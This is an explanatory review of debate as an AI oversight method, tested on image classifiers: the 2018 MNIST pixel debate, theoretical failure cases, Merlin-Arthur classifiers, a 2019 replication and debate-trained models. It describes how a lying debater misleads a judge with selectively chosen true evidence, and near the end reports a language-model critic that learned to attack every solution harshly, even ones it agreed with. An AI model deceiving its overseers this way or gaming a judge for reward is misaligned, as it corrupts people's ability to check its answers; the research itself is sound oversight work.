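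A longer debate would help Bob here if Alice ran out of strong pixels first. Suppose his next two pixels are worth 0.9 each and hers 0.4 each. With four pixels per side the debate would be tied, and with five Bob would win by 0.5. In general, the log-odds for the truth based on the whole picture equal the judge's final log-odds plus the unused evidence for the truth minus the unused evidence for the lie. In the first picture, Bob wins comfortably with +2.0 even though evidence worth a net +13 remains hidden.

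Independence also lets the judge stop a debate early, if both sides reveal their strongest evidence first. After two pixels each in the first picture, Bob leads by 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. Alice's next pixel can't be worth more than her last one, 0.8, so she can no longer catch up. Kovařík and Carey point out that similar reasoning limits how far the judge can be from the truth, but with this many pixels the limit is very loose. After all six moves, a judge who knows only that each of the other 144 pixels is weaker than the ones already shown must allow for up to 0.5 from each in Alice's favour. That adds up to 72, against Bob's lead of 2.0, so the judge still can't be certain what the picture shows, even though the winner of the debate was certain after four moves.

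Irving and colleagues saw a related difficulty for debates in words. Their argument for short debates relies on the rule that refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win. That rule suits a chain of reasoning, which fails if any link fails, but not a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is stated too confidently. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work. In the pixel game, a debater cannot state confidence or tell the judge that many more weak pixels support the same digit.

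In real pictures too, the strongest evidence is less reliable than the total. For each picture, the 2026 follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, found the four-cell view that made a frozen judge most confident in any class. On MNIST, that class was the true one for 90.44% of the pictures, close to the 93.53% that the judge got right when its probabilities were averaged over every possible view. On a version of MNIST altered so that every digit had the same average picture and the same pairwise correlations between pixels, the most convincing view was right for only 71.95%, and the average for 94.73%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the most convincing view was right for 40.86% and the average for 49.09%.

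One agent chose all four cells in those measurements, so they describe the evidence available to a debater, not the outcome of a debate. They also depend on the judge. The most convincing view is the most convincing to this particular network, and part of the drop may come from the network's mistakes rather than from anything misleading in the pictures. Kovařík and Carey's judge cannot make such mistakes, because it has the true weight of every pixel.

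Even with correct weights, the 88% in the example is not a reliable probability, because the judge calculates it as if the six pixels were a random sample, when they are the best three that each side could find. A judge that took this selection into account would also infer from Alice's weak pixels that, if her best evidence for a 6 is worth only 1.2, the rest of the picture contains nothing stronger for her side.

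### Where real pixels depend on one another

The pixels in a handwritten digit depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same stroke, and a writer who slants one stroke tends to slant the others. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls the assumption of independent features unrealistic for most datasets and points out that a feature's importance in an image depends strongly on what surrounds it.

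As a result, the weights can no longer simply be added together. Suppose Bob's two best pixels, worth 2.0 and 1.5 on their own, lie next to each other on the top bar of the 5. Almost every picture with ink at one also has ink at the other, so the second might add only 0.3 once the judge has seen the first. Bob's total would fall from 4.5 to 3.3 and the judge's belief from 88% to 69%. He would probably do better with a pixel from another stroke, even one that is weaker on its own. A debater therefore has to search for good combinations of pixels rather than take the strongest ones from a list.

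The order of moves also matters again if the worth of a pixel depends on which others are visible, because whoever moves last can pick the pixel that most weakens the evidence from those already revealed. The second player had an advantage in every version of the 2018 game. Perfect play would not produce that advantage if the pixels were independent and had fixed weights.

Evidence that cannot be faked also lets the honest side win with pieces that are worthless individually. Wäldchen and colleagues study this in a game related to debate. A classifier called Arthur sees part of a picture, chosen either by Merlin, who wants Arthur to name the right class, or by Morgana, who wants Arthur to name a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose it and may answer "Don't know!". The aim is to prove that Merlin's selections carry information about the class, using only how often Merlin succeeds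 and how often Morgana fools Arthur.

Correlated features make this hard to prove. The paper's main example has 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The second class has six pictures that each show a different one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears exactly once in each class, so the formula above gives each a weight of 0. But Merlin and Arthur can agree that any fruit stands for the first class and any fish for the second. This works on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only on the other two. Wäldchen and colleagues use the term "asymmetric feature correlation" for a set of features that is spread over many pictures in one class but concentrated in a few pictures of the other.

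Wäldchen and colleagues give a separate counterexample for the 2018 debate setup, in which the judge sees evidence from both sides together. In simplified form, each picture consists of two numbers. One class contains (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4) and so on. A 3 alone doesn't identify the class, because it fits one picture from each. The honest debater always reveals the smaller number, and the judge always chooses the matching picture with the larger sum. If the picture is (3, 4), the honest debater reveals the 3, and the judge chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). The liar can repeat the 3, which changes nothing, or reveal the 4, which confirms that the picture is (3, 4). The honest debater wins only because the judge's rule fits how the honest debater chooses numbers. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that a debate can succeed without informative features unless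 the judge or the data are restricted further.

They found more encouraging evidence with real digits when they tested their own game on MNIST, using two classes at a time (2 against 4 and 6 against 9). In one example, all 13 pictures in the dataset that contained the fragment Merlin chose from a 4 were 4s. In another, all 16 pictures that contained a fragment of a 2 were 2s. These fragments were real evidence for the true class, as OpenAI's intuition would predict, although telling two digits apart is easier than choosing among ten.

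The 2018 judge was fully trained before the first debate, so it could not have developed a private code with the honest debater. But the liar faced the same fixed judge and could look for true pixels that the judge weighed wrongly.

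## How can a liar win by showing only true pixels?

With six pixels and precommitment, the liar won on 11.1% of the MNIST test images, even though every pixel the judge saw was real. Some lies succeeded far more often than others.

### Lies about a missing stroke

Irving and colleagues compared two confusion matrices, which count how often each digit is mistaken for each of the others. The judge's errors on six random pixels were scattered over many pairs of digits, while the successful lies in precommitted debates clustered on two claims, 8 and 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

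In both of those lies, the false digit has all the strokes of the true one and something extra. An 8 has ink almost everywhere a 5 does, plus strokes at the upper right and lower left that close its two loops. A 9 is roughly a 4 with the top closed. To refute the lie, Bob, the honest debater, would have to show that the extra stroke isn't there, but the rules let the debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. If Bob could reveal black pixels, he could prove that a digit is not an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

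The reverse lie is much harder to tell. If the picture is an 8 and Alice, the liar, calls it a 5, Bob can reveal ink at the lower left, where a 5 has none. If she calls a 5 a 6, he can reveal ink in the top right corner. The ink-only rule hurts Bob most when the ink of the true digit fits almost entirely inside the digit Alice has named.

Invented figures can illustrate how much black pixels might help. Suppose Bob's best ink pixel against the claim of an 8 appears in 90% of 5s and 70% of 8s. Its weight, the natural logarithm of 90/70, is only 0.25. Suppose also that a spot at the lower left has ink in 3% of 5s and 60% of 8s. That spot is black in 97% of 5s and 40% of 8s, so a black pixel there has a weight of 0.89, more than three times as much. One black pixel still isn't proof, because the stroke of an unusual 8 might pass just beside it. Alice could also use black pixels, such as one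 in a gap in a badly written 5. Irving and colleagues did not run a version with black pixels, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

### A judge that expects random pixels

The missing stroke would matter less to a judge that accounted for who chose each pixel and why. If the picture really were an 8, Alice could prove Bob wrong in one move by revealing ink at the lower left. If she doesn't, that is strong evidence that there is no ink there. The 2018 judge can't make this inference because it treats chosen pixels as if they were random.

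Suppose Alice falsely claims that a picture of a 5 shows an 8, and Bob argues for the 5. A 5 and an 8 each have 150 ink pixels, and in a typical 8, nine of them lie in places that are unusual for a 5. This 5, like most handwritten ones, is a little untidy and has three pixels in those places. A randomly drawn ink pixel is therefore three times as likely to come from there if the digit is an 8. Alice reveals all three, and the judge, treating them as random draws, multiplies the odds of an 8 by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Suppose Bob's three best pixels each favour the 5 by only 4 to 3, because an 8 has ink in nearly the same places. Together they multiply the odds of a 5 by about 2.4. A judge who started with even odds ends at about 11 to 1 for the 8.

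Alice could have found three such pixels in either digit, so finding them is no evidence of which digit it is, and the correct factor is 1 rather than 27. The judge is right about how often ink appears in each place, but it treats the pixels Alice searched for as a random sample, for which 27 would be correct.

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate makes the same mistake but is otherwise exact. The 2018 network must also generalise from limited examples. A digit with 150 ink pixels allows about 14 billion selections of six, and the network trained on roughly 65 random selections from each of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures. With 10,000 rollouts before every move, Alice can look for selections that would almost never occur at random, where the network's output may be wrong.

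### Training a judge against harmful pixels

Training a judge on harmful selections can give it some protection. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) trained such a judge on MNIST for a different game, designed to make agents show the judge the smallest set of pixels that would settle its decision. The agents take turns, and each sees the picture and the previous agent's selection before proposing its own. An agent scores more for a smaller selection. It also gets a large bonus if it changes the judge's decision by adding pixels to the previous agent's selection, and a large penalty if the next agent changes the decision by adding pixels to its selection.

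This game rewards agents for finding weaknesses in the judge, so Hudson and colleagues defended it in two ways:

- They trained three largely independent subnetworks inside one network, so that the judge works roughly like a panel of three. A selection that fools one of them is less likely to fool the others.
- For each training image, they looked for a few extra pixels that would reduce the judge's confidence in the correct digit the most. They added these true but harmful pixels to the visible ones and trained the judge to give the right answer anyway.

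They also trained the judge on pixel selections of many sizes, half of them chosen without favoring ink over background. Unlike the 2018 judge, it therefore learned to use black background pixels as evidence.

To measure the effect, Hudson and colleagues removed one defence at a time and retrained the agents, using images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. For every final selection of pixels, they searched for additional pixels that would change the judge's decision and checked whether the decision matched the one on the full image. They counted a decision as changed if at least 25 percentage points of probability moved between digits, even if the judge's top digit stayed the same.

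| Judge | Average pixels shown | Correct digit named | Selections that no check overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defences | 15.1 | 94.5% | 77.5% |
| Without the three subnetworks | 15.5 | 94.3% | 58.8% |
| Without training on harmful pixels | 22.6 | 96.8% | 33.5% |

Training on harmful pixels made the bigger difference. Without it, two thirds of the selections failed a check, even though the agents showed more pixels. This difference doesn't appear in the accuracy column, where the three figures are within the margin of error of one another. A judge can be easy to mislead even if it names the right digit almost every time when agents try to inform it.

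The last column is also an upper limit, because the search can miss harmful pixels. The defended judge remained vulnerable in a separate test on full-size images. Hudson and colleagues added up to 32 true pixels to each selection, one at a time, always picking the pixel that moved the judge most. With the original training settings, the agents showed 31.4 pixels on average, and only 40.7% of their selections passed.

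Stricter training of the agents raised that share. Hudson and colleagues penalised an agent for the worst of eight possible follow-ups instead of the average of four, and during training they gradually lowered the size of the shift that counted as a change. By the end, 90.6% of selections passed the same test of resistance to misleading additions, but the judge needed more evidence, with the agents showing 71.5 pixels. Both figures had more than doubled.

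These percentages aren't comparable with the liar's 11.1%, because the attacker in this test had up to 32 moves and no opponent, and it could succeed without making the judge choose a wrong digit. Hudson and colleagues did not rerun the 2018 debate with their judge. Their results suggest that some of the liar's wins came from weaknesses in the judge that better training would have removed, but they don't show how many.

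### Questions on which an exact judge fails

Better training can't prevent every error, because even a judge that knows every probability exactly gets some questions wrong. The truth always wins in feature debate if either debater alone can reveal every relevant feature. But Kovařík and Carey show in Proposition 10 that when the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, one more than each debater may reveal, the error on a scale from 0 to 1 can be 1 in the worst case and one half on average. This doesn't happen for every such question. They construct three kinds of question on which debate does badly, each resembling a way ordinary debates fail.

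**Conjunctions.** Suppose the question is whether four particular pixels all contain ink, and the true answer is yes. Each pixel has an even chance of containing ink, independently of the others, and each debater may reveal three. Bob reveals three of the four, and Alice reveals three irrelevant pixels. One relevant pixel remains hidden, so the judge gives "yes" a 50% chance. If the question covered eight pixels, five would remain hidden and the judge would give "yes" a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%.

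Bob has to show every part of his case, while Alice only has to avoid helping him. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. The same imbalance arises when Bob has to prove that a stroke is missing. Even if he could reveal black pixels, he would have to cover every path the stroke might take, and Alice could stay away from that part of the picture.

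The worst case in Proposition 10 uses a more extreme conjunction. Each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether *N* + 1 of them are all exactly 1. Even when they are, Bob can reveal only *N* of them. The chance that the hidden one is exactly 1 is zero, so the judge still believes that the answer is 0 when it is 1. Kovařík and Carey suggest that features with only two equally likely values would give the same result, but the error would then be one half, as the four-pixel example shows.

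**Exclusive-or.** Now suppose the question is whether an odd number of those four pixels contain ink, and each pixel again has a 50% chance of containing it. After seeing three pixels, the judge is still at 50%, because the fourth is as likely as not to switch the count between odd and even. Neither debater can reveal all four alone, and whoever would lose from the full count can withhold the last one.

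The debaters know the true answer, but the only optimal answer for them to give is one half, the judge's final belief. That answer is off by one half for every possible picture, which gives the average error in Proposition 10. Moving second brings no advantage here, so this failure would not show the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey recommend looking for, a large gain from having the last word.

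A small change makes the judge's answer to the same question unstable. Suppose each of the four pixels has only a 1% chance of containing ink, but in this picture all four do. Before the debate, the judge puts the chance of an odd count at about 4%. Revealing one ink pixel raises it to 97%, because more ink is unlikely. A second lowers it to 2%, a third raises it to 99%, and the fourth settles it at 0%. Each reveal reverses a confident answer, so if the debate stops before the fourth pixel, the debater who moved last wins.

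**Distracting evidence.** A liar can also use up the honest debater's turns. Suppose two people debate whether a bridge is safe, and it is. The liar truthfully reveals that an inspector found a crack, which makes the bridge look dangerous. The honest debater replies, also truthfully, that engineers repaired the crack a week later. This returns the judge to their original view, but the honest debater has one fewer turn to present the evidence that the bridge is safe.

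Kovařík and Carey write this as an extra factor in the question:

$$f'(w)=f(w)\,S(x,y),\qquad S(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=1 \text{ and } y\neq 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the original question, *x* is the unlikely problem and *y* is the equally unlikely fix. While both are hidden, they don't affect the judge's expectation, because a problem is so unlikely. If the liar reveals that *x* is 1, the expectation falls to 0 and stays there until the honest debater reveals that *y* is 1.

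A question can contain many such pairs, and explaining one away may take several facts. If it takes three, the honest debater needs three turns to answer each of the liar's. A liar who moves last can reveal a pair that nobody has time to explain. The judge in this example never calculates wrongly, but it stops receiving facts at a moment that the liar has chosen.

Nobody has shown that MNIST contains questions this bad, and the 2018 win rates suggest that the honest debater does better on handwritten digits. Kovařík and Carey construct these cases to show what can go wrong in the worst worlds, but they warn that such behaviour might become normal if the judge starts with a biased view of which worlds are likely.

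### A judge that may decline to answer

The judge in a pixel debate must choose a winner, however poor the evidence. The Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues lets its judge, Arthur, answer "Don't know!" instead. That answer counts as a failure for Merlin, the helpful selector, but not as a success for Morgana, the hostile one.

The hostile selector, Morgana, is useful because she stops Merlin and Arthur from relying on an arbitrary code. Suppose Arthur has to tell boats from islands in photographs, and every photograph contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree that Merlin will show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither patch shows whether the picture contains a boat or an island. Morgana can break this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur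 answer "island". Arthur's best response is to say "Don't know!" to either patch. Merlin then has to show part of the boat itself, which Morgana can't find in a picture of an island.

Two error rates measure how well this works, each taken for whichever of the two classes is worse:

- Completeness is the share of pictures that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's pixels. The error rate ε_c is the share that Arthur gets wrong or declines to classify.
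- Soundness is the share of pictures on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. The error rate ε_s is the share on which she succeeds.

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone. Arthur could get perfect soundness by always saying "Don't know!", but he would then have no completeness. The code of sea and sky has perfect completeness but no soundness.

Wäldchen and colleagues use the two rates to calculate how informative Merlin's selections must be. They define precision by taking the pixels that Merlin selects from one picture and finding all pictures that contain the same pixels. Precision is the share of those pictures that belong to the same class, averaged over Merlin's selections. With two equally common classes, 50% means that the pixels carry no information. Their Theorem 2.11 guarantees that

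$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\alpha^{-1}B^{-1}\varepsilon_s}$$

*B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on pictures that contain something Merlin could use. It is 1 if they do equally well and lower if Morgana is the weaker searcher. The last quantity, κ, measures asymmetric feature correlation, the problem in the fish and fruit example.

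Suppose both error rates are 5%, the classes are equal in size and Morgana searches as well as Merlin. The theorem then guarantees a precision of at least 90% if κ is 1, 71% if κ is 6 and 44% if κ is 20. The last bound is uninformative, because a coin toss would achieve 50%. A weak Morgana also weakens the guarantee, as a large κ does, because her failures may only mean that she didn't search hard enough.

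In the example with fish and fruit, κ is 6 because the fish spread across six pictures in one class all appear in a single picture in the other. Both error rates seem low at 1/7, or about 14%, but the true precision is only 50%, and the theorem guarantees only 36%.

For real pictures, κ is usually unknown. It can't exceed the number of different features in a single picture, but that limit is too large to be much help if a feature may be any subset of the pixels, because a picture with *d* pixels then contains about 2^*d* features. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore assume that κ is small and that Morgana is not much weaker than Merlin. They conjecture that even when a dataset has a large κ, finding the features that exploit it would be computationally hard for Merlin.

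In their experiments with pairs of MNIST digits, the measured precision was always above the calculated minimum, which supports this assumption for those digits. The minimum was close to the measured precision for large selections of pixels but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. This is a drawback for a game like the 2018 one, where the judge sees only six pixels.

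The guarantee was tightest when Merlin and Morgana selected pixels by the same method, either a trained network or a direct search for the best pixels. It became too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana searched directly on the test images, because Merlin had to generalise from training images and Morgana did not.

### From pixels to concepts

Selecting pixels works much less well on complicated photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) keeps Merlin, Morgana and Arthur but has the selectors reveal concepts, such as an object or its colour, instead of pixels. A separate, fixed model first converts each picture into concept scores, so neither selector can change a score. For photographs, this model compares the picture with a fixed vocabulary of words and phrases. Each selector picks 32 of the concepts, and Arthur sees only those.

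Turan and colleagues compared this system with a pixel version on three sets of photographs and two sets of computer-generated scenes. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, ImageNet-1k has larger ones in 1,000 classes, and COCOLogic has photographs sorted into classes by logical rules. The computer-generated CLEVR-Hans scenes show simple shapes, and for these the selectors picked 12 concepts instead of 32.

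| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.27% | 96.31% | 83.32% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.06% | 99.65% | 67.04% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 42.57% | 97.70% | 75.42% | 97.87% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.59% | 99.99% | 98.92% | 100.00% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.61% | 99.88% | 97.89% | 100.00% |

The pixel version worked on the simple scenes but not on the photographs. On CIFAR-100, Morgana rarely fooled Arthur, but Merlin rarely convinced Arthur of the right class either. High soundness is easy to reach when the judge recognises so little. With concepts, both soundness and Merlin's success rate were high, and on CIFAR-100 the system did slightly better than an ordinary classifier that saw the whole picture (81.45%). On ImageNet-1k, the ordinary classifier was ahead, with 76.01%.

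Part of the improvement comes from the model that produces the concept scores, which had already been trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The scores are that model's estimates, so they can be wrong in a way that revealed pixels can't. Morgana can't alter a score, but she can select one that is already wrong. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or overlapping concepts can reduce accuracy, and that their system inherits some of the scoring model's biases.

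Using concepts doesn't remove the uncertainty in the theorem, which still depends on κ and α. Turan and colleagues say these cannot, in general, be estimated from data. Precision is also hard to measure directly, because the same selected concepts must appear in several pictures, and finely graded scores almost never match exactly. Turan and colleagues therefore use the theorem to motivate their design and measure only completeness and soundness.

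## Did the result hold when others repeated it?

The 2018 figures all came from one team, which trained one judge for each debate length. In 2019 Vojta Kovařík, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal built their own version of the experiment at the AI Safety Camp, where small volunteer teams work on a research problem. Their win rates were close to the original ones, though they tested far fewer pictures. They also tried longer debates, weaker and stronger debaters, pictures of clothes, and a classifier that learned from the outcomes of debates.

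### The 2019 repetition

The camp team kept the rules of the game but changed the search to standard MCTS, which normally means UCT instead of PUCT. As a result, 10,000 rollouts may not have produced the same quality of play in both experiments.

The team ran debates of 4, 6 and 10 pixels and gave the debaters from 0 to 100,000 rollouts per move. A debater with no rollouts picks its pixels at random, so without precommitment the 0-rollout result is the random-pixel baseline. Stronger debaters need more computation, so the team used fewer pictures to test them. At the strongest setting, a ten-pixel debate with precommitment takes 18 million rollouts per picture, even with only one game for each lie and order of play. The margins of error below are 95% margins for a win rate of about 75%.

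| Rollouts per move | Pictures tested | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | ±4.2 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±8.5 points |

A hundred pictures are enough to confirm the larger effects. If the 2018 win rate of 74.4% for six pixels without precommitment is right, a sample of 100 pictures would usually give a rate between 66% and 83%, still above the 59.4% for random pixels. But that sample is too small to check the weakest 2018 result, a gain of 2.8 points when the honest debater moved first in the four-pixel game. The camp team attributed the differences between its figures and the originals to the small samples and the different search rule, either of which could account for several points.

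The honest win rate was also lower at 100,000 rollouts than at 10,000. The team thought this might be chance, which is plausible, since two separate samples of 100 pictures often differ by five or six points. But the liar also searches more at 100,000 rollouts, so a small real drop is possible.

### More pixels and stronger debaters

The honest debater won more often with six pixels than with four, and even more often with ten. Part of that rise would happen without any debate, because the judge sees more pixels. In the 2018 experiment, the judge's accuracy rose by 11.2 points when it saw six random pixels instead of four, while the honest debater's win rate without precommitment rose by 14.7 points.

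Giving both debaters more rollouts helped the honest one, at least up to 10,000. This is encouraging for debate, since the proposal depends on the honest debater winning when both sides play well. But under precommitment, some of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a debater with few rollouts is more likely to lose one of the nine games by accident.

The team's most interesting finding is that weak searchers had a very large advantage when they moved second, but most of it disappeared once the debaters were strong. The team concluded that responding to the opponent is not decisive in this game, and conjectured that the last mover mainly benefits from having less to calculate. This is plausible because, with 1,000 rollouts, a debater can try every possible final move about seven times, while the opponent, one move earlier, can sample only a small part of the possible endings.

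The 2018 results fit this less well. With 10,000 rollouts and no precommitment, the honest debater in the six-pixel game still did 14.1 points better when it moved second, measured over 10,000 pictures. Perhaps 10,000 PUCT rollouts were still too few to find good opening moves. Part of the advantage may also survive in perfect play, with the camp's samples too small to show it, since a five-point edge is only five pictures in a hundred. Later that year, Kovařík and Carey proposed treating a large gain from moving second as a warning sign. If the conjecture is right, such a gain would be informative only between debaters strong enough that poor search couldn't explain it.

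### Clothes instead of digits

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, with ten classes and small greyscale pictures, but it shows clothes, shoes and bags. The honest debater won somewhat less often than on MNIST at every length of debate. The camp team attributed this to the search, because clothes fill more of the frame than pen strokes do and so give the debaters more non-black pixels to choose from. The team estimated that this made the branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn, about ten times as large.

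That estimate is too high. A picture has only 784 pixels, and a typical digit has about 150 non-black ones, so no picture can have much more than five times as many. The number of possible games grows much faster than the number of non-black pixels, though. A garment with 300 non-black pixels allows about 67 times as many six-move games as a digit with 150.

A bigger tree makes the search harder for both debaters, so it doesn't obviously favour the liar. Clothes may also be easier to lie about. A pullover and a coat share most of their outline, and in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* an ordinary classifier that saw the whole picture correctly identified 90.51% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures, against 99.24% of the digits. The sparse judge in that study did better with four random cells of clothing (66.66%) than with four of a digit (60.59%), so random fragments don't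 seem to be the problem. If poor search were the whole explanation, the gap between the two datasets should close as the debaters get more rollouts. The camp team used 100 pictures at the strongest settings, which was too few to check this precisely.

### Would a debater choose the true answer?

The camp team criticized both its own measurements and those of 2018 because the honest win rate covers only debaters assigned to be honest. It doesn't show whether debaters free to choose their own answers would choose the true one.

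For its final measure, the team rejected a simple option, the chance that the true answer beats an alternative picked at random, because it doesn't show whether some false answer does better. The truth may win 99.9% of such debates while a false answer wins even more, or win only 51% while every other answer does worse.

The team therefore treated the choice of answers as a game of its own. Let $v(a,b)$ be the average payoff, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, to a debater who argues for answer $a$ against an opponent who argues for $b$. For digits, this gives a ten by ten table. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random mixtures of answers, from which neither debater can gain by changing its own. The truth-promotion likelihood is

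$$\mathrm{tpl}(Q)=\mathbf{E}_{\sigma}\big[\sigma(\text{true answer})\big]$$

where σ is an equilibrium strategy drawn uniformly from all the equilibrium strategies for question $Q$, and σ(true answer) is the probability with which it picks the truth. The result is 1 if the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the true answer, and 0 if the only equilibrium is for both to give the same false one.

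Some invented cases show how this differs from the honest win rate. In each, the picture is a 4, the starting player is chosen at random, and any digit that isn't mentioned loses to any that is.

| Outcomes of the debates | Honest win rate with precommitment | Truth-promotion likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 beats every other digit, whoever starts | 1 | 1 |
| 9 beats 4, 7 beats 9 and 4 beats 7, whoever starts | 0 | 1/3 |
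| Between any two of 4, 9 and 3, the second mover wins | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the digits work like rock, paper and scissors, so optimal debaters pick each a third of the time. The honest win rate is 0 because a picture counts as a loss if even one lie succeeds. In the third row, 4, 9 and 3 are equally good choices, so debaters have no reason to prefer the 4.

The camp team did not measure the truth-promotion likelihood, which takes a lot more computation than the honest win rate. It needs debates between all 45 pairs of digits, including pairs in which both are false, while the honest win rate needs only the nine pairs that include the true digit.

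The 2018 figures do give a rough lower limit on the average truth-promotion likelihood. With six pixels and precommitment, the honest debater beat every lie on 87.4% of pictures when it moved first. Irving and colleagues' strategy-stealing argument implies that under perfect play it would also beat every lie on those pictures when moving second. The true digit would then be the only equilibrium choice on those pictures, so the average would be at least 87.4%. For four pixels the limit is 83.8%. Both limits assume the search found the right winner, but they suggest that the objection, though correct, doesn't overturn the original result for digits.

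### A classifier that learns from debates

The camp team also built a small version of what debate is ultimately for, training a system when nobody can supply the right answers. The system was an ordinary neural network that saw whole MNIST pictures. Training repeated the following steps:

1. The network looks at a picture and proposes a digit.
2. Two MCTS debaters hold a six-pixel debate about the proposal. One defends the proposed digit, and the other has no digit of its own and tries to make the judge choose anything else.
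3. If the judge's top digit is the proposed one, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make that answer more likely for such pictures.
4. If it isn't, the network learns nothing from that debate.

The network never received a true label. The judge was a sparse classifier, which has to learn from labelled fragments, so information about the labels reached the network only through verdicts based on six pixels. Training was stable over several runs, and the network's final accuracy was significantly higher than the honest win rate in the debates that trained it. The team thought this was probably because some of the errors cancelled out.

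An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a proposal of the true digit wins 64% of the time, a proposal of any given false digit wins 4% of the time, and the untrained network proposes all ten digits equally often. Then 64% of the winning proposals are true. The other 36% are spread over nine digits, so for any kind of picture, the network is trained on the true digit far more often than on any other. Once the network proposes the true digit 90% of the time, more than 99% of the winning proposals are true. The judge still rejects the true digit in 36% of the debates about it, but the network only misses an update each time.

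The judge's errors cancel out only if they are scattered. If the judge regularly mistakes 4s with nearly closed tops for 9s, the network will learn to call them 9s, and further training will reinforce this.

It is much less clear that debate contributed anything. To save computation, the team used debaters with only 100 rollouts, fewer than the number of non-black pixels in a typical digit. They said that training with such weak debaters should work about as well as training on random pixels. The network may therefore have learned just by pooling many noisy verdicts. Pooling can be very effective. In the 2026 follow-up, the judge did far better when its probabilities were averaged over every view than it did on one random view. Kovařík and Carey later cited the experiment as a demonstration of how to train an image classifier by debate. It does show that the training loop runs and can produce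 a network more accurate than its judge's individual verdicts. The team expected stronger debaters to improve accuracy further but lacked the computing power to train with them.

Researchers have since trained language models in a similar loop. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, one model proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a second criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is valid. The proposer's accuracy rose over training, ending higher than in training without a critic but lower than when the true answers determined the rewards. These results come from one run of each version, and the differences disappeared when a stronger model judged.

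Meanwhile, in the longer form of the debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it. The proposals kept improving anyway. As in the digit experiment, wrongly rejecting an answer does limited damage. The training method compares the reward for each of eight attempts at a problem with their average, so it can still favor correct solutions as long as the judge rejects them less often than wrong ones.

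### Demonstrations and explanations

A later browser demonstration lets visitors draw a digit and watch two agents debate it. Its debaters are trained neural networks, so unlike the 2018 debaters they have to generalise to new drawings. The liar names a false digit at the start but, unlike in 2018, wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, which removes most of the honest side's benefit from precommitment. The judge was trained with about a tenth of each picture visible, or roughly 78 pixels, many more than a short debate reveals. The demonstration includes no win rates, so it doesn't test the 2018 result.

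Kori and colleagues have used debates about images since 2022 for a different purpose, to explain why an existing classifier gave the answer it did. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), two agents argue for and against the classifier's output. Their arguments are features the classifier has extracted from the image, and each agent learns its own strategy for choosing them. The agents may disagree about which side a feature supports. In an everyday example from the paper, one agent mentions pineapple on the pizza as a reason to avoid a restaurant, but the other likes pineapple and counts it as a reason to go.

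Kori and colleagues measured how often the agents agreed, how often one persuaded the other, and how faithfully the debate reflected the classifier. On two datasets and two types of classifier, they found their debates more faithful than conventional explanation methods. But a debate can be faithful to a classifier that is wrong about the picture. If the classifier calls a 4 a 9, a good explanation has to show what made the 4 look like a 9, which is what the dishonest debater would do in the 2018 game. Their results therefore neither support nor undermine the finding that honest debaters usually win.

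## Does the opponent add anything that one agent choosing the pixels would not?

The 2018 experiment and its 2019 repetition both compared debate with randomly chosen pixels. In a debate, agents who can see the whole picture choose the pixels, and they also work against each other. Either difference could explain why the judge does better. Separating their effects requires a third condition, consultancy, in which a single agent chooses the pixels.

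*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the 2026 follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong, added a condition called consultancy, in which one agent chooses the pixels without an opponent. When the judge had learned only from random evidence, adding an opponent made the agents' answers more accurate, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. When the judge had learned from evidence that agents chose for it, debate had no clear advantage.

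### One agent or two, with the same judge

The consultant in the follow-up runs the judge on all 58,905 possible views of a picture, each showing four of the 36 cells. It then shows the view and names the class that together get the highest probability from the judge.

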